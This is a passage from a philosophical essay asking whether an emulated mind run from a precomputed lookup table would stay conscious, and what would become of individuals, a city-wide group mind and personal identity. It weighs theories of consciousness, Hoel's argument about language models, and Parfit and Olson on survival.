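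Examining a system's inner workings might settle the question. In *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, Kanai and Ma (2026) propose comparing systems by how each possible interference with one inner part would change the others. Disrupting a brain's workspace, for example, should make vision, memory and speech lose access to its contents at the same time. Hall's table has no part whose failure would have this effect, unless its memory number keeps a separate record of the workspace. Kanai and Ma had earlier identified a system's inner states only by the behaviour they would lead to, much as one can work out from a complete table the smallest machine that would behave the same way. They now consider that approach incomplete, because it makes a lookup table equivalent to whatever it replaces.

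According to *higher-order thought theory*, a person sees the arrow consciously only if a further state represents them as seeing it. Blocky's brain still forms that state, because the signals it depends on haven't changed. If the thought "I am seeing red" is enough, he consciously sees red. If the thought must also be about an existing visual state, the answer depends on whether the active row of the table counts as one.

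For a whole mind, the answer depends on the memory number. If the number records every part of the original mind, some digits register the arrow and others represent oneself as seeing it. In a trimmed table, a single serial number might stand for both, and it is hard to say that one part of a serial number is about another part. It is even harder to find such a representation in a history-indexed table, which stores only what has reached the senses and what to do next. Chandaria and colleagues class higher-order theory as fully computational, so the machine's material doesn't rule out consciousness, but the theory doesn't specify how a state must be stored to count as a representation.

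### Feedback loops

*Recurrent processing theory*, proposed by the neuroscientist Victor Lamme, is less favourable to Blocky. Signals from the eye first sweep forward through the visual system, which is enough for reflexes and picking out simple features. In this theory, experience begins only when higher areas send signals back to lower ones. *The Unfolding Argument* (Doerig, Schurger and colleagues, 2019) describes the evidence. When people see a figure against a background, activity in the early visual cortex rises after about 100 milliseconds as the feedback arrives. The rise is missing when a mask hides the figure or the subject is under anaesthetic.

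Blocky's table removes the loops inside his visual cortex. If conscious vision depends on those loops, he is blind but sincerely says that he sees, which is the kind of mistake Pelczar and Chalmers found unbelievable. A recurrent theorist could avoid this conclusion by counting the larger loop from the rest of Blocky's brain into the table and back. But the table would then be an acceptable substitute for the circuits the theory was designed to explain.

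Hall's table also contains a loop, because each new memory number goes into the next lookup. If any loop were enough, a switch that flips at every input would be conscious. Chandaria and colleagues point out that the theory has a similar difficulty with real brains, where loops are everywhere, including in circuits that seem unrelated to consciousness. The theory requires feedback between areas at different levels of processing, and the table has no such areas. The table's long time step also makes the theory hard to apply, because one lookup would cover roughly the whole forward sweep and the next much of the feedback.

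### Integrated information

The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi and colleagues developed *integrated information theory* (IIT) from what they take to be the essential features of every experience. An experience is specific, since seeing a black piece on a draughtboard rules out seeing a white one. It is also unified, since nobody experiences the left and right halves of a face separately. According to IIT, consciousness therefore requires a physical system whose present state, as a whole, constrains the system's own past and future.

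Φ (phi) measures this. To find it, one divides the system where the division does the least damage and works out how much of the system's influence on itself is lost. Suppose two lamps are wired so that each lights up if the other was on a moment ago. Cutting the wires stops the lamps from affecting each other. Two lamps with separate switches never affected each other, so separating them loses nothing and their Φ is zero.

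The wiring can make an enormous difference. Chandaria and colleagues reproduce an example of two networks with six on-off units each. One passes signals mostly in one direction and has a Φ of 0.48. The other is a lattice full of loops and has a Φ of 11,452. (The unit is the "ibit", which measures a system's power over itself and isn't an ordinary bit of information.)

Physical cause and effect matter in IIT because an experience exists for the system that has it, whether or not anyone else is looking. A program is an outsider's description of what a machine is doing, while what the machine can do to itself depends on its components and their connections. A programmer can simulate a million neurons that all influence one another, but the chip still carries out instructions in sequence, and most of its components directly affect only a few others. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021)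 predicts that a computer would amount to many separate parts without meaningful causal structure, whatever software it runs. *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) concludes from IIT that even a flawless simulation of a human brain would lack consciousness. IIT allows for a conscious silicon brain, but its parts would have to affect one another physically much as neurons do.

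Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, worked this out for a system small enough to analyse completely. It has four on-off units and a Φ of 391.25 ibits. They designed a basic stored-program computer that simulates it perfectly. The computer has 117 units, but its Φ is below 6 ibits. This result didn't depend on which system the computer was simulating. They conclude that a computer could reproduce our behaviour, possibly even by simulating our neurons, without reproducing our experience.

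This calculation shows what IIT implies but is no evidence that IIT is true. Applying the result to a data centre takes some extrapolation, because the computation needed to find Φ grows exponentially with the size of the system. If the extrapolation is right, Hall's story goes wrong before the table is introduced, because the neuron-by-neuron em never had the person's experience. Replacing the em with a table therefore takes none of that experience away.

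According to IIT, using tables could change the experience of an em that ran on brain-like hardware. Suppose engineers built a brain from chips physically connected like neurons, then replaced its visual region with a memory chip. The memory chip's cells hold their values without affecting one another, so the region would probably no longer be part of the integrated whole. The theory then implies that the em would lose its visual experience, or have a different one, while still describing the view exactly as before.

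IIT also conflicts with Maudlin's premise that idle machinery can't affect an experience. According to *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), even inactive elements count, and Albantakis says that silent neurons may contribute if their connections work. This reasoning doesn't extend to the idle rows of a lookup table, which are nearly all of its rows at any moment. A silent neuron counts because of what it would do to its neighbours if it fired, and an unread row has no comparable effect on the other rows.

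According to IIT, whether a mind run from a lookup table is conscious depends on the hardware that runs it. Doerig and colleagues show how to insert a highly integrated device into a one-way network and then cancel its effect on the output. Their network could report seeing a picture of a cat while, according to IIT, it experienced the smell of ham. Someone could presumably do the same to the machine that runs Hall's table. IIT would then imply that the machine had experiences unrelated to the em's life.

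### The same reports from a different machine

Doerig and colleagues use such cases to argue that nobody can test theories like IIT and recurrent processing theory. Their argument uses *unfolding*, which replaces a network that contains loops with a *feedforward* network, in which signals travel only one way. For example, if a looped network updates itself ten times before answering, an engineer can lay out ten copies of it in a row, each feeding the next. More general theorems show that a feedforward network can match the outputs of any looped one to any desired accuracy, though it often needs far more neurons.

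They imagine a surgeon who replaces the part of a patient's brain that processes sound with a feedforward implant. It receives and sends the same signals as the original, so the patient still says things like "I hear the drizzle of the rain". The argument then runs as follows:

1. The science of consciousness relies on physical measurements, which researchers interpret by means of what people report.
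2. Every looped system has feedforward counterparts with the same inputs and outputs.
3. No experiment can tell them apart except by looking inside.
4. Looking inside can't show which one is conscious, because what has to be inside is the question the science is trying to answer.

A theory that ties consciousness to loops is therefore false if it allows that the patient still hears, and no evidence could ever support it if it implies that the patient is deaf. The same argument applies if a lookup table replaces the implant.

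Doerig and colleagues think workspace and higher-order theories escape the unfolding argument, because these theories require a function rather than a wiring pattern. They sketch a feedforward workspace in which each layer copies the workspace's contents to the next, and other processes can read them at any layer. But this network has separate senses, a workspace and processes that read it, and Hall's table has none of these. So a theory can survive the argument and still imply that the table isn't conscious.

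Kleiner and Hoel (2021), in *Falsification and consciousness*, argue that the problem affects nearly every theory. Researchers test a theory by comparing a *prediction* with an *inference*. The prediction is the experience someone should have according to the theory, given what is happening inside them. The inference is the experience researchers attribute to that person based on what they say or do. A mismatch between the two is evidence against the theory.

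Suppose an em says that it sees a red apple, and a theory predicts from the em's workings that it experiences red. Researchers then replace those workings with a lookup table that gives the same answers. They would still infer an experience of red from the answers, but the theory may now predict no experience at all. Kleiner and Hoel show that some substitution of this kind exists whenever predictions and inferences can vary independently, so the theory is already false if the inferences are right. Basing the prediction on the report itself avoids the mismatch, but then the prediction and the inference can never disagree, and no experiment could count against the theory.

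Ganesh (2021), in *No Substitute for Functionalism*, replies that under some functionalist theories, a system's internals can change without changing the theory's prediction. These theories define a state by how it relates to inputs, outputs and other states, regardless of how the machine encodes it. Ganesh gives the example of two tollbooth circuits that count to eight and start again. Only one contains feedback, and they encode the count differently, but the same abstract description with eight states fits both. A theory based only on that description must make the same prediction for both circuits. Ganesh proves that no substitution can falsify such a theory, and suggests that workspace theory may be one.

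The proof protects the theory, but the states it uses are the ones that can be recovered from complete behaviour. If the original em was conscious, a theory of this kind therefore implies that its table is conscious too. Ganesh denies that this makes the theory unfalsifiable, because a single output reveals only part of a machine's state. Two people may both press the button for "no arrow" although only one of them would remember an arrow if asked later, and their experiences could differ according to the theory. This is a fair answer if "report" means what someone says during one experiment. If it means everything they would say in any possible experiment, the prediction depends only on the report, and the objection that no experiment could count against the theory still applies.

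### Whose reports count as evidence?

Defenders of IIT reject the assumption that a substitute's reports are as good as a person's. Albantakis argues that we can validate theories of consciousness only through our own experience, in healthy adults who can report it. Each of us can check our own reports against what we feel, but nobody has done this for the feedforward implant or the table. On this approach, researchers should first find the theory that best explains human experience and then apply it to everything else. Astronomers similarly identify the gases in a star from the light the same gases give off in a laboratory.

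The comparison also shows a weakness in the approach, because astronomers can separate the gases and test each one, whereas broadcasting, feedback and high integration tend to occur together in a waking brain. Doerig and colleagues suggest this is because integrated networks do a great deal with few neurons, and a brain has to fit inside a skull. High Φ could therefore accompany human consciousness without being consciousness itself, and experiments on people may not show which of these features a table would need.

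Herzog, Schurger and Doerig (2022) go further in *First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument*. They argue that if the same words can come with any experience or none, then on IIT experience has no influence on what people say about it. We then couldn't trust reports of experience, including the ones from which IIT derived its starting points. IIT's defenders can answer that in a human brain the same physical structure both constitutes the experience and produces the report, so experience could play a part in our reports even if some other machine could produce the same words without it.

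The defenders have a stronger case with lookup tables than with implants. Like the grandmother's letter about her knee, a table's "I see red" may be good evidence of an earlier experience but is weak evidence that anything sees red during the lookup. A theory that predicts no experience in the table would contradict the table's reports of current experience, but we have no good reason to believe those reports.

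### From tables to language models

Hoel later turned the dilemma into an argument that today's large language models are not conscious. These are AI systems trained on text to predict how it continues. In the basic version that *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness* considers, training has fixed all the model's internal settings, so conversation doesn't change them. The argument goes like this:

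1. The only thing about a lookup table that could support a theory on which it is conscious is its pairing of inputs with outputs. That pairing also determines everything the table reports, so such a theory could never conflict with the reports. Hoel calls it trivial, assumes that trivial theories are false, and concludes that the table isn't conscious.
2. A network with a single hidden layer can approximate the language model as closely as anyone likes, and a table can replace that network. The outputs stay the same throughout.
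3. A theory on which the model is conscious and the table isn't must therefore rely on something lost along the way, such as the model's many layers.
4. But then its prediction changes while the reports don't, so the substitution falsifies it.
5. A theory on which both are conscious is trivial, by the first step.

A one-layer network with one hidden unit for every possible input is effectively a lookup table. Engineers can make it narrower without changing its outputs, and Hoel thinks the only important difference is then how much it compresses the answers. Since compression can vary while the reports stay the same, he concludes that it can't be what makes a system conscious. This would also rule out Shieber's compactness condition as an account of experience.

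A related theorem considers replacing an em's program with the shortest one that behaves the same, the opposite extreme from a table. Every computable function has a shortest program, even if nobody can find it, so the replacement is possible in principle. If a theory's prediction changes while behaviour stays the same, the mismatch falsifies the theory. If the prediction stays the same for every program with that behaviour, it depends only on behaviour, and the theory is trivial. Hoel uses this argument against higher-order theory and most other theories that appeal to computation or representation, which Doerig and colleagues had considered safe.

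One objection to the fourth step of the argument about language models is that Hoel has already concluded that the table isn't conscious, yet he counts a theory as false for predicting that it has no experience, because the table reports experiences. Hoel considers ignoring reports from substitutes, but replies that this would protect theories artificially, and that anyone who gives no weight to non-human behaviour has no reason to think a language model conscious in the first place. That reply works less well for ems. The main reason for thinking that an em might be conscious is that it copies the workings of a conscious person's brain, and this reason doesn't depend on trusting what the em says.

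### Learning as a way out

An argument against consciousness in language models would be worth little if it also ruled out consciousness in people. Hoel thinks his doesn't, because people never stop learning. Each experience changes the brain a little, so the same question may get a different answer tomorrow. A fixed table always gives the same output for the same input, so it can't replace a person in an experiment that tests learning. Hoel adds that learning must continue throughout an experience. If it stopped for a moment, a fixed system could replace the person for that moment, and the dilemma would return. He presents learning as necessary for consciousness but doesn't claim that it is sufficient.

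A table that looks up each reply using the whole conversation so far could imitate learning. Hoel rejects it as a substitute for a person because a person hears only the latest remark, so the two receive different kinds of input. He says the same of language models, which receive the earlier conversation again each time they reply.

Hall's table is harder to exclude, because it carries its own memory. The same words can get a different answer the next day, so by Hoel's definition the table isn't a static system. He also allows that a substitute might learn by changing its internal memory. But the table's rows never change, and it learns only by moving to a row that someone has already written. Hoel mentions a stricter kind of learning, in which the memory can't be separated from the process of reading and writing it. Requiring this kind of learning would exclude Hall's table, but it would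 probably also exclude the neuron-by-neuron em on an ordinary computer.

A HashEm that uses a stored result ends up having learned something, but the gradual changes that make up learning happened earlier, when the result was first computed. If a mind has experience only while those changes are happening, the HashEm has none during the stretch it skips.

### Does a table that nobody could build refute anything?

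In June 2026, the blogger julianrdcosta objected to the lookup table in Hoel's argument in a post titled *Any Realizable Implementation of a Sufficiently Large Lookup Table Must Be Conscious*. The post uses the example of Pythia-12b, a fairly small language model that distinguishes 50,688 word fragments and can take in 2,048 of them at once. The model fits in about 40 gigabytes, but a table of its responses to every possible input would need about 1.8 × 10<sup>9641</sup> bytes. Nobody will ever observe such a table, and an inference about experience is supposed to come from observing a system. According to julianrdcosta, there is therefore no inference to compare with the theory's prediction, so no mismatch can occur. The post adds that anything we actually meet that talks like a language model must have some non-trivial structure inside.

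In a reply beneath the post, Hoel says that the substitutions don't have to be physically possible. He argues that if someone could define a machine that would falsify general relativity, physicists wouldn't ignore it just because it was too big. He adds that the table is only the extreme case in a series of substitutions, and that the argument could use one-layer networks or shortest programs instead.

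As with Block's machine, size alone doesn't make the counterexample irrelevant. But Hoel's comparison assumes that we know what the enormous machine would show. The table would give the same answers as the model it copies, but the dispute is about whether those answers would be evidence of experience, and building the table wouldn't settle that. The other links may also help less than he suggests, since a one-layer network that matched the model closely might have to be impossibly wide too. The blog post establishes less than its title claims. Compilers and chess programs also have non-trivial structure, and the post gives no reason to think that this particular structure brings experience with it.

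### The verdicts compared

Few of these theorists directly discuss a lookup table like Hall's. In the comparison below, "own" marks a verdict that a theory's supporters have stated, and "inferred" marks one that follows from applying the theory's requirements to such a lookup table.

| View | A table for the visual cortex | A table for a whole mind | Source of the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global workspace | Vision probably survives | Not conscious if a workspace needs separate parts; possibly conscious if only its function counts | Inferred; Albantakis describes both readings |
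| Higher-order thought | Vision survives if the thought of seeing is enough | Depends on whether the memory number represents the em's own states | Inferred |
| Recurrent processing | Vision is lost if the loops inside the cortex are the ones that matter | Not conscious, unless passing on a memory number counts as feedback | Inferred |
| IIT, on an ordinary computer | The em never had the person's experience | The same | Own for a simulated brain, from Findlay and colleagues; inferred for tables |
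| IIT, on brain-like hardware | Vision is lost or altered | The person's experience is lost | Inferred |
| Functionalism that ignores encoding | Vision survives | Conscious if the original was | Own for neural networks and Turing machines, from Ganesh; inferred for tables |
| Functionalism that includes inner mechanisms | Depends on which mechanisms matter for vision | Not conscious if the table lacks the mechanisms that matter | Own that matching behaviour is not enough, from Kanai and Ma; the rest inferred |
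| Continual learning | Unclear, since the rest of the brain still learns | Not conscious if the table is static; unclear for Hall's, which updates its memory | Own for static tables, from *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness*; the rest inferred |

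## What becomes of individuals when their dealings with each other are skipped?

Scientists built their theories of consciousness to explain single brains, but the last steps of Hall's story affect a whole society. Suppose Ada and Ben spend the evening talking after work, and the next day they send a report to a client outside the city, who sees only the report. While they talk, Ben mentions that this client dislikes long reports, and they laugh about a colleague who once locked himself in a cupboard. Ada thinks, without saying so, that she would rather have been a painter.

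If the computer looks up the evening instead of simulating it, what happens to Ada and Ben depends on what the engineers chose to store.

| What the table stores | What remains of the evening | What remains of Ada and Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Both complete minds, as they are the next morning | The client's taste, the cupboard story and the thought about painting | Two complete minds that remember an evening the computer didn't simulate this time |
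| Only differences that could ever affect what leaves the city | The client's taste, and anything else an outsider could get them to reveal | Two minds that can still run, with fewer memories |
| Only what leaves the city | A shorter report | Nothing that corresponds to either of them |

### Three ways to store an evening

Ada and Ben lose least if the table stores complete minds. Each remembers the other laughing, and their memories agree. An exact match would almost always mean copies of them had already had this evening, so somebody may have experienced it earlier. Ada can also rely on her memory to know what Ben is like, since he would have said exactly what she remembers. But he didn't say it to her, and someone who values a friend's company, not just the memory of it, would think both of them had missed something.

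If the engineers keep only the differences that could affect the city's exports, they can replace the true result of the evening with any result that is easier to compute and would lead to the same exports, whatever arrived from outside. They can drop the cupboard story if the client can only send orders and receive reports, but they have to keep it if the client could write to Ada to ask how her evening was and she would answer honestly.

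A table for Ada's mind alone would have to keep the story, because Ben could bring it up and she would have to respond. Once the table covers the whole city, Ben's remarks are no longer inputs, and their conversations are as internal to the system as unspoken thoughts. In *Troubles with Functionalism* (1978), Block points out that whoever specifies a system decides which signals count as its inputs and outputs, and in Em City that decision determines whose memories the engineers can delete.

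The deletions also affect the hours the computer still simulates. Ada doesn't think of the cupboard at breakfast, and she and Ben have one less thing to laugh about at lunch. If the gap in her memory upset her enough to change her work, the engineers would have to restore the memory, but they can ignore any effect that stays inside the city.

Storing only the exports removes both minds, but the table can still work. For example, Ada and Ben each say yes or no to a proposal, and the client learns only whether they agree. The client can ask either of them to reconsider, and whoever is asked switches their answer.

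| Ada | Ben | What the client learns | State in the smallest table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | They agree | 1 |
| No | No | They agree | 1 |
| Yes | No | They disagree | 2 |
| No | Yes | They disagree | 2 |

The smallest table with the right outputs needs only two states, because every request switches the city from one to the other, whoever receives it. State 1 doesn't determine what Ada thinks, because it includes cases where her answer is yes and cases where it is no. Apart from the words it reports, this table is identical to the one that replaced a counter of odd and even inputs.

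### Lives without outward effect

An em can also disappear completely. Suppose Dora reads, paints and listens to her neighbours' gossip, but nothing she does ever affects anyone else. Let *d* be Dora's state, *r* the state of the rest of the city and *x* whatever arrives from outside. Then:

- what leaves the city depends only on *r* and *x*;
- the next *r* depends only on *r* and *x*;
- the next *d* depends on *r*, *d* and *x*.

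Given the same *x*, two versions of the city with the same *r* but different Doras send out the same things and arrive at the same next *r*. This holds at every later step too, so no series of messages from outside could distinguish the two versions. The smallest machine therefore represents both versions as one state, which leaves Dora out. If she could have been in a million different states, removing her can make the list of city states a million times shorter.

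The engineers could remove Dora even if she had a dozen close friends, provided they removed the whole group and its members affected only one another. They can also remove effects that cancel out. If Ben puts a joke in every report and an editor always deletes it, the table can omit both the joke and the deletion. Even people who do useful work may not get separate records in the table. If Ada and Ben check the same figures and always reach the same result, one record can cover both.

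Dora may still have had a mind, just as someone who dies alone on an island and leaves no trace has still lived. But her case creates a problem for input-output functionalists. If they test only whether the city's outputs match, a table that passes may preserve whatever mind the city had, but it needn't preserve Dora's. To protect her, they have to test each em separately, so that her replies to her neighbours count as outputs. They then need a reason to draw the boundary around each em, and they can't get one from the city's behaviour.

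### Why friendship would go first

If an em works for eight hours, sleeps for eight and has eight for leisure, leisure uses half the computing its waking life requires. Customers who pay only for work pay nothing directly for that half. Routine work might also go into the table early because it repeats, but the table would still have to reproduce the finished product. For leisure, the table would only have to reproduce the side effects on the next day's work. Ems may work better after a pleasant evening, for example, and friends help each other when a deadline is close. An owner could store those effects without computing the evening that produced them. Hall says the city would stop computing recreation, among other things, and these incentives suggest recreation would be among the first.

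An exact table would preserve more of private life than one might expect, because nearly any conversation could change a word in somebody's report, and the table would have to keep whatever caused the change. But the client would probably pay the same for either wording, and once the engineers treat equally valuable reports as interchangeable, they can delete far more. They need approximate matching anyway to find enough matches, so the client's tolerance for different wording threatens Ada's evenings more than the mathematics of small machines does.

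Outsiders couldn't rely on the ems to complain about skipped interactions. If Ada can write letters, an accurate table produces the letters she would have sent, including cheerful accounts of evenings that the computer never simulated. Restricting her mail would save her owner storage, because the table only needs to keep memories that outsiders can ask about. A cousin who wrote every week with detailed questions about her life would therefore protect much of her memory, though not necessarily the experiences behind it.

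### Could the city be one subject?

If the individuals disappear, the city itself might still be conscious. Philosophers have discussed similar cases since Block imagined a robot body with a crowd of little men in its head. A card on the wall shows the current state, and each man follows one rule. For example, when the card reads "G" and a particular light comes on, one man presses a particular button and changes the card to "M". In a larger version, a billion people in China do the same job by radio for an hour, while satellites display the current state.

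This is essentially Hall's table with a person in charge of each row. Block argues that the nation would have your functional organisation, because it would have responded as you would to any input in any state, including those that never came up. He still doubts that there would be anything it was like to be the whole system. We know that brains can have experience because we have brains and experience. The nation's cries of pain don't give us a similar reason to think it has experience, because its designers built it to imitate our cries.

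Block suggests that a billion people might be enough, but with one row each they could only run a table with a key of about 30 bits, which is roughly what the detailed neuron model described earlier needs for a single cell. Later discussions often have each citizen act as a neuron instead. That would also take more people than China has, but only about a hundred times as many. The change matters to causal-organisation functionalists, who can accept that a nation of people acting as neurons has a mind, because its parts affect one another as a brain's do. They can still deny that a nation of people acting as table rows has one.

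Real countries might be conscious as they are. In *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious* (2014), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel starts with creatures that materialists would probably accept as conscious. One is a squid-like alien whose brain is spread over limbs that can detach and roam while exchanging light signals. Another looks like a woolly mammoth, talks and jokes like a person, and has ten million insects in its head instead of neurons. If these aliens are conscious, a being can be conscious even when its parts are separated in space or are themselves animals. Consciousness also doesn't require great intelligence, since rabbits have it.

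Schwitzgebel then argues that the United States has everything materialists usually look for in a conscious being. Its people exchange about a trillion bits per second through video alone, if one in 300 of them is watching at a megabit per second. The country also responds to threats, pursues goals, counts its own population and announces its positions to other countries. He isn't sure whether this shows that the country is conscious or that materialists need better criteria.

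As long as the computer simulated all its citizens, Em City would meet these criteria about as well as the United States does. If a group has a mind of its own, that mind presumably depends on interactions between its members. If the computer looked up those interactions in a table instead of simulating them, the city could lose its experience while every citizen kept theirs.

When the table covers everything, the city still responds to threats and can still announce its policies, but no information passes between citizens. Schwitzgebel's aliens don't help us decide whether that matters, because they have complex activity inside them as well as the behaviour. He doesn't require fast parallel processing, because an alien who behaved like us might think one step at a time, but even that alien would take the steps that the table skips.

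### Citizens who think about the city

The philosopher François Kammerer proposes a principle that would deny consciousness to the United States in *How a materialist can deny that the United States is probably conscious* (2015). Roughly, a group isn't conscious if it acts as though it were only because its members consciously think about the group. More exactly, a whole that would otherwise have some conscious state lacks it when two conditions hold:

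1. Some part has a job that requires it to have conscious thoughts about the whole.
2. If no part had such thoughts, the whole would lose the organisation that normally produces the conscious state.

In Kammerer's view, the United States couldn't behave as it does if no Americans thought about it. The insects in the mammoth's head don't think about the mammoth, so the mammoth can be conscious.

For the same reason, the principle would probably deny that Em City was conscious while its citizens ran it. Once the engineers store only exports, no citizens are left to think about the city, so the principle no longer applies. An input-output functionalist who accepted the principle might have to say that the city became conscious when its last citizen disappeared. A causal-organisation functionalist can avoid this result because the table lacks the organisation that would make the city conscious.

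Kammerer's reason for the principle suggests another way out. He thinks we should attribute consciousness to something only if we can't explain its behaviour by the mental states of other subjects, which is why we don't credit puppets or books with minds. If the engineers filled the table by running the ems, the ems' thoughts explain what the table does, so the city is more like a book.

Schwitzgebel's reply, *Is the United States Phenomenally Conscious?* (2016), describes a man, Leo, who processes the video that lets a conscious group see part of an ocean trench. On Tuesday he learns that the group exists but keeps working as before. On Wednesday he is depressed and nearly stops, but thinking of the group keeps him going. If his job now requires that thought, the group stops seeing that part of the trench until he feels better on Thursday, even though the group's behaviour never changes.

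Kammerer could answer that the job never required the thought, since Leo managed without it on Monday. But if "required" is read that strictly, the principle may exclude nothing. Schwitzgebel imagines replacing all Americans with unconscious substitutes who behave exactly as they do. If Hall's table lacked experience, it would be a single substitute of this kind for the whole population.

### Agents without experience

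In *What is it like to be a group agent?*, List (2015) separates agency from experience. An agent has states that represent its surroundings, states that represent what it wants, and the ability to act on both. Companies and courts can meet these conditions, and can even be aware of things in the sense of having information and using it. List's own university, for example, is mostly inactive during the holidays but responds if there is a scandal.

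A city that stored only its exports could pass as an agent of this kind. Its customers would predict its actions by considering what it wanted and knew, just as they did when it had citizens. List also thinks we should look inside a group to see what makes it behave as an agent. Inside this city, we would find a single number that might not have separate parts for what the city wanted and knew.

List draws on integrated information theory to explain why he doubts that groups have much experience. Organisations divide into departments that work fairly independently. A board of directors would still function to some extent if a few members behaved at random. Most of the thinking takes place inside individual people. This suggests that a group is poorly integrated.

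None of these reasons applies to a city without departments, directors or people. The theory's rule against overlapping conscious systems wouldn't exclude the city either, because the city would have no citizens to overlap with. But the theory still implies that the city, like any other program, would have little or no experience on ordinary hardware.

The verdicts for the city before and after the replacement are as follows.

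| Condition | Every citizen simulated | Only exports stored |
|---|---|---|
| Would respond correctly to any input (Block) | Yes | Yes |
| Pursues goals and responds to threats (Schwitzgebel, List) | Yes | Yes, judged from outside |
| Has many parts that exchange information (Schwitzgebel) | Yes | No |
| Monitors itself (Schwitzgebel) | Yes | It can issue reports about itself, but no part does any monitoring |
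| Doesn't depend on members who consciously think about it (Kammerer) | Probably not | Yes, unless the ems who filled the table count |
| Is highly integrated (List) | Probably not | Probably not |

So the table-run city keeps the features that outsiders can observe but loses most of the features that would explain them. It is therefore a weaker candidate for a single mind than the city it replaced, except by Kammerer's test. List also holds that groups can be responsible for what they do without mattering morally in their own right, because only individuals ultimately matter. On that view, the city might owe a client compensation for a late report even though it no longer contained anyone the client could wrong.

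### Could Ada still be in the table?

If McDermott is right that a lookup table can be an optimised version of an intelligent program, a table for a city might contain Ada and Ben as patterns among its rows.

Ada can't be the rows alone, because a complete table has rows for every life she might have led, including one in which she and Ben are close friends and another in which they can't stand each other. At most, she could be a pattern in the sequence of rows that the machine actually reads. Something then has to determine which features of that sequence belong to her.

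List's discussion of integration suggests measuring how much one part of a system depends on another by randomising the second part's state and seeing how unpredictable the first becomes. In a full emulation, randomising Ben's neurons would affect Ada only through what she saw and heard of him, but randomising half of her own neurons would disrupt the other half immediately. A scientist who didn't know how many people lived in the city could therefore find them by looking for groups of parts that depend mainly on one another. This should also work between lookups if the table stores complete minds, because the computer goes on simulating them.

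The method doesn't work if each state of the city is just a number, because the result depends on how the engineers write the numbers. The four combinations of opinions in the earlier example fit into two binary digits. The first digit could record Ada's opinion, and the second could record either Ben's opinion or whether he agrees with Ada. In both versions, the next value of each digit depends only on its present value and the client's requests, so the method finds two independent units. These are Ada and Ben in the first version, but Ada and whether she and Ben agree in the second.

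Someone could instead supply a codebook that translates the city's states into Ada's. Block's example of a rich sheik shows the problem with allowing any codebook. The sheik manipulates Bolivia's economy until its credits and debits match the workings of his own mind, using quantities as strange as the fifth time derivative of the balance of payments. Block takes for granted that the economy still wouldn't have mental states. A codebook that arbitrary could translate the table's states into Ada's, but it could also translate them into the states of people who had never lived in the city. With the two-state table, no codebook could recover Ada's opinion from the present state alone, because each state covers both of her possible answers. The codebook would also need a record of how the two of them started and who had reconsidered since, and the information about Ada would then come from that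 record.

Outsiders would probably identify individuals by name. If they can write to Ada and Ben separately, the table has to keep whatever determines each one's replies, so someone could sort its states by how "Ada" would answer. This would identify a personality as it appears in letters. If Ben had always written Ada's letters, the sorting would mistake something of Ben's for Ada's. Dora, who never wrote to anyone, couldn't be identified this way.

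## Would they be the same people who were uploaded?

An outsider who recognised Ada's personality in the city's letters still wouldn't know whether it belonged to the woman whose brain the engineers had scanned. In *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) distinguishes two kinds of sameness. Two white billiard balls can be exactly alike and still be two balls. If someone paints one red, it looks different but is still the same ball. Hall stipulates that the em keeps the person's memories, quirks and personality, but this guarantees only that the two are alike. When he asks "Me?", he wants to know whether they are one person, which anyone deciding whether to have their brain scanned would also want to know.

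The scan might kill Ada and create someone new, or she might survive as an em and then cease to exist when the engineers replace the em's workings with a lookup table.

### Animals and brains

In *The Central Dogma of Transhumanism*, the philosopher Eric Olson argues that nobody could survive as an upload, however accurate the scan. He thinks we are material things, probably animals, and that a material thing lasts only if some of its matter carries over from one moment to the next. Eating and breathing replace nearly all of a person's atoms over the years, but a thing can't exchange all its matter at once. Olson thinks you can't send a person to a computer as a file for the same reason you can't send a dog by telegraph. The animal stays behind, alive or dead. His argument also applies if we are brains, because the scan leaves the brain behind too.

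Parfit describes a similar view, the Physical Criterion, on which you survive only if enough of your brain still exists to be a living person's brain. On either view, the em is at best a new person, so converting it to a table can't affect whether the original Ada survives.

It might still matter to the new person. Suppose this person is the computer itself, and the engineers load the table onto the same hardware. All the material stays in place, so by Olson's test nothing necessarily ceases to exist. Someone who thinks we are animals could compare the conversion to a severe brain injury, which an animal can survive even if its mind doesn't.

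### Three kinds of cause

Parfit imagines a machine that records the state of every cell in his body, destroys the body and sends the record to Mars, where another machine builds an exact replica from new matter. Parfit has died according to the Physical Criterion, but he may only have travelled according to the Psychological Criterion.

The Psychological Criterion starts from direct psychological connections, such as remembering an experience, carrying out an intention or continuing to hold a belief. A person today and a person yesterday are *strongly connected* if they have at least half as many of these connections as nearly everyone has from one day to the next. Psychological continuity is an overlapping chain of strong connections. You are the same person as someone in the past if you are psychologically continuous with them, the continuity has the right kind of cause, and it hasn't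 branched into two candidates.

This already limits how far engineers can trim an em's memories. The chain holds if Ada keeps 60% of the usual connections each day but breaks if she keeps only 40%, even if nobody who reads her letters can tell. Parfit admits that nobody can say precisely how many connections are enough, so the exact figure shouldn't matter much.

He then gives three readings of "the right kind of cause". The *Narrow* reading requires the normal cause, which includes the continued existence of the brain. In his example, a climber is knocked unconscious in a fall and later hears from a companion what the companion shouted just before it. Years afterwards the climber seems to remember the shout. The climber did hear it, but the apparent memory isn't a real one, because it comes from the companion's account. The *Wide* reading accepts any reliable cause, and the *Widest* accepts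 any cause at all.

Suppose the em intends to phone Ben, and its memory number includes this intention. The machine looks up that number together with the sensory input and finds a new number that still includes the intention. After thousands of lookups, it finds the muscle signals for picking up the phone. Without the intention, the memory number would have been different and led to other rows. So the phone call depends on the intention, even though the engineers worked out in advance how it would.

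| How the later state comes about | Normal cause? | Reliable cause? | Any cause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada's own brain keeps working | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The engineers scan her brain and run an emulation | No | Yes | Yes |
| The machine reads a row computed from the emulation | No | Yes | Yes |
| The machine finds a near match and adjusts it | No | Only if the errors stay small | Yes |
| A table happens to match her by pure chance | No | No | No |

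The lucky table fails even on the Widest reading, because nothing in Ada's life caused its rows or its starting state. The computed table does as well as the emulation on all three readings. So anyone who thinks Ada survived the scan because a reliable process preserved her psychology can't object that the computed table's rows are the wrong kind of cause.

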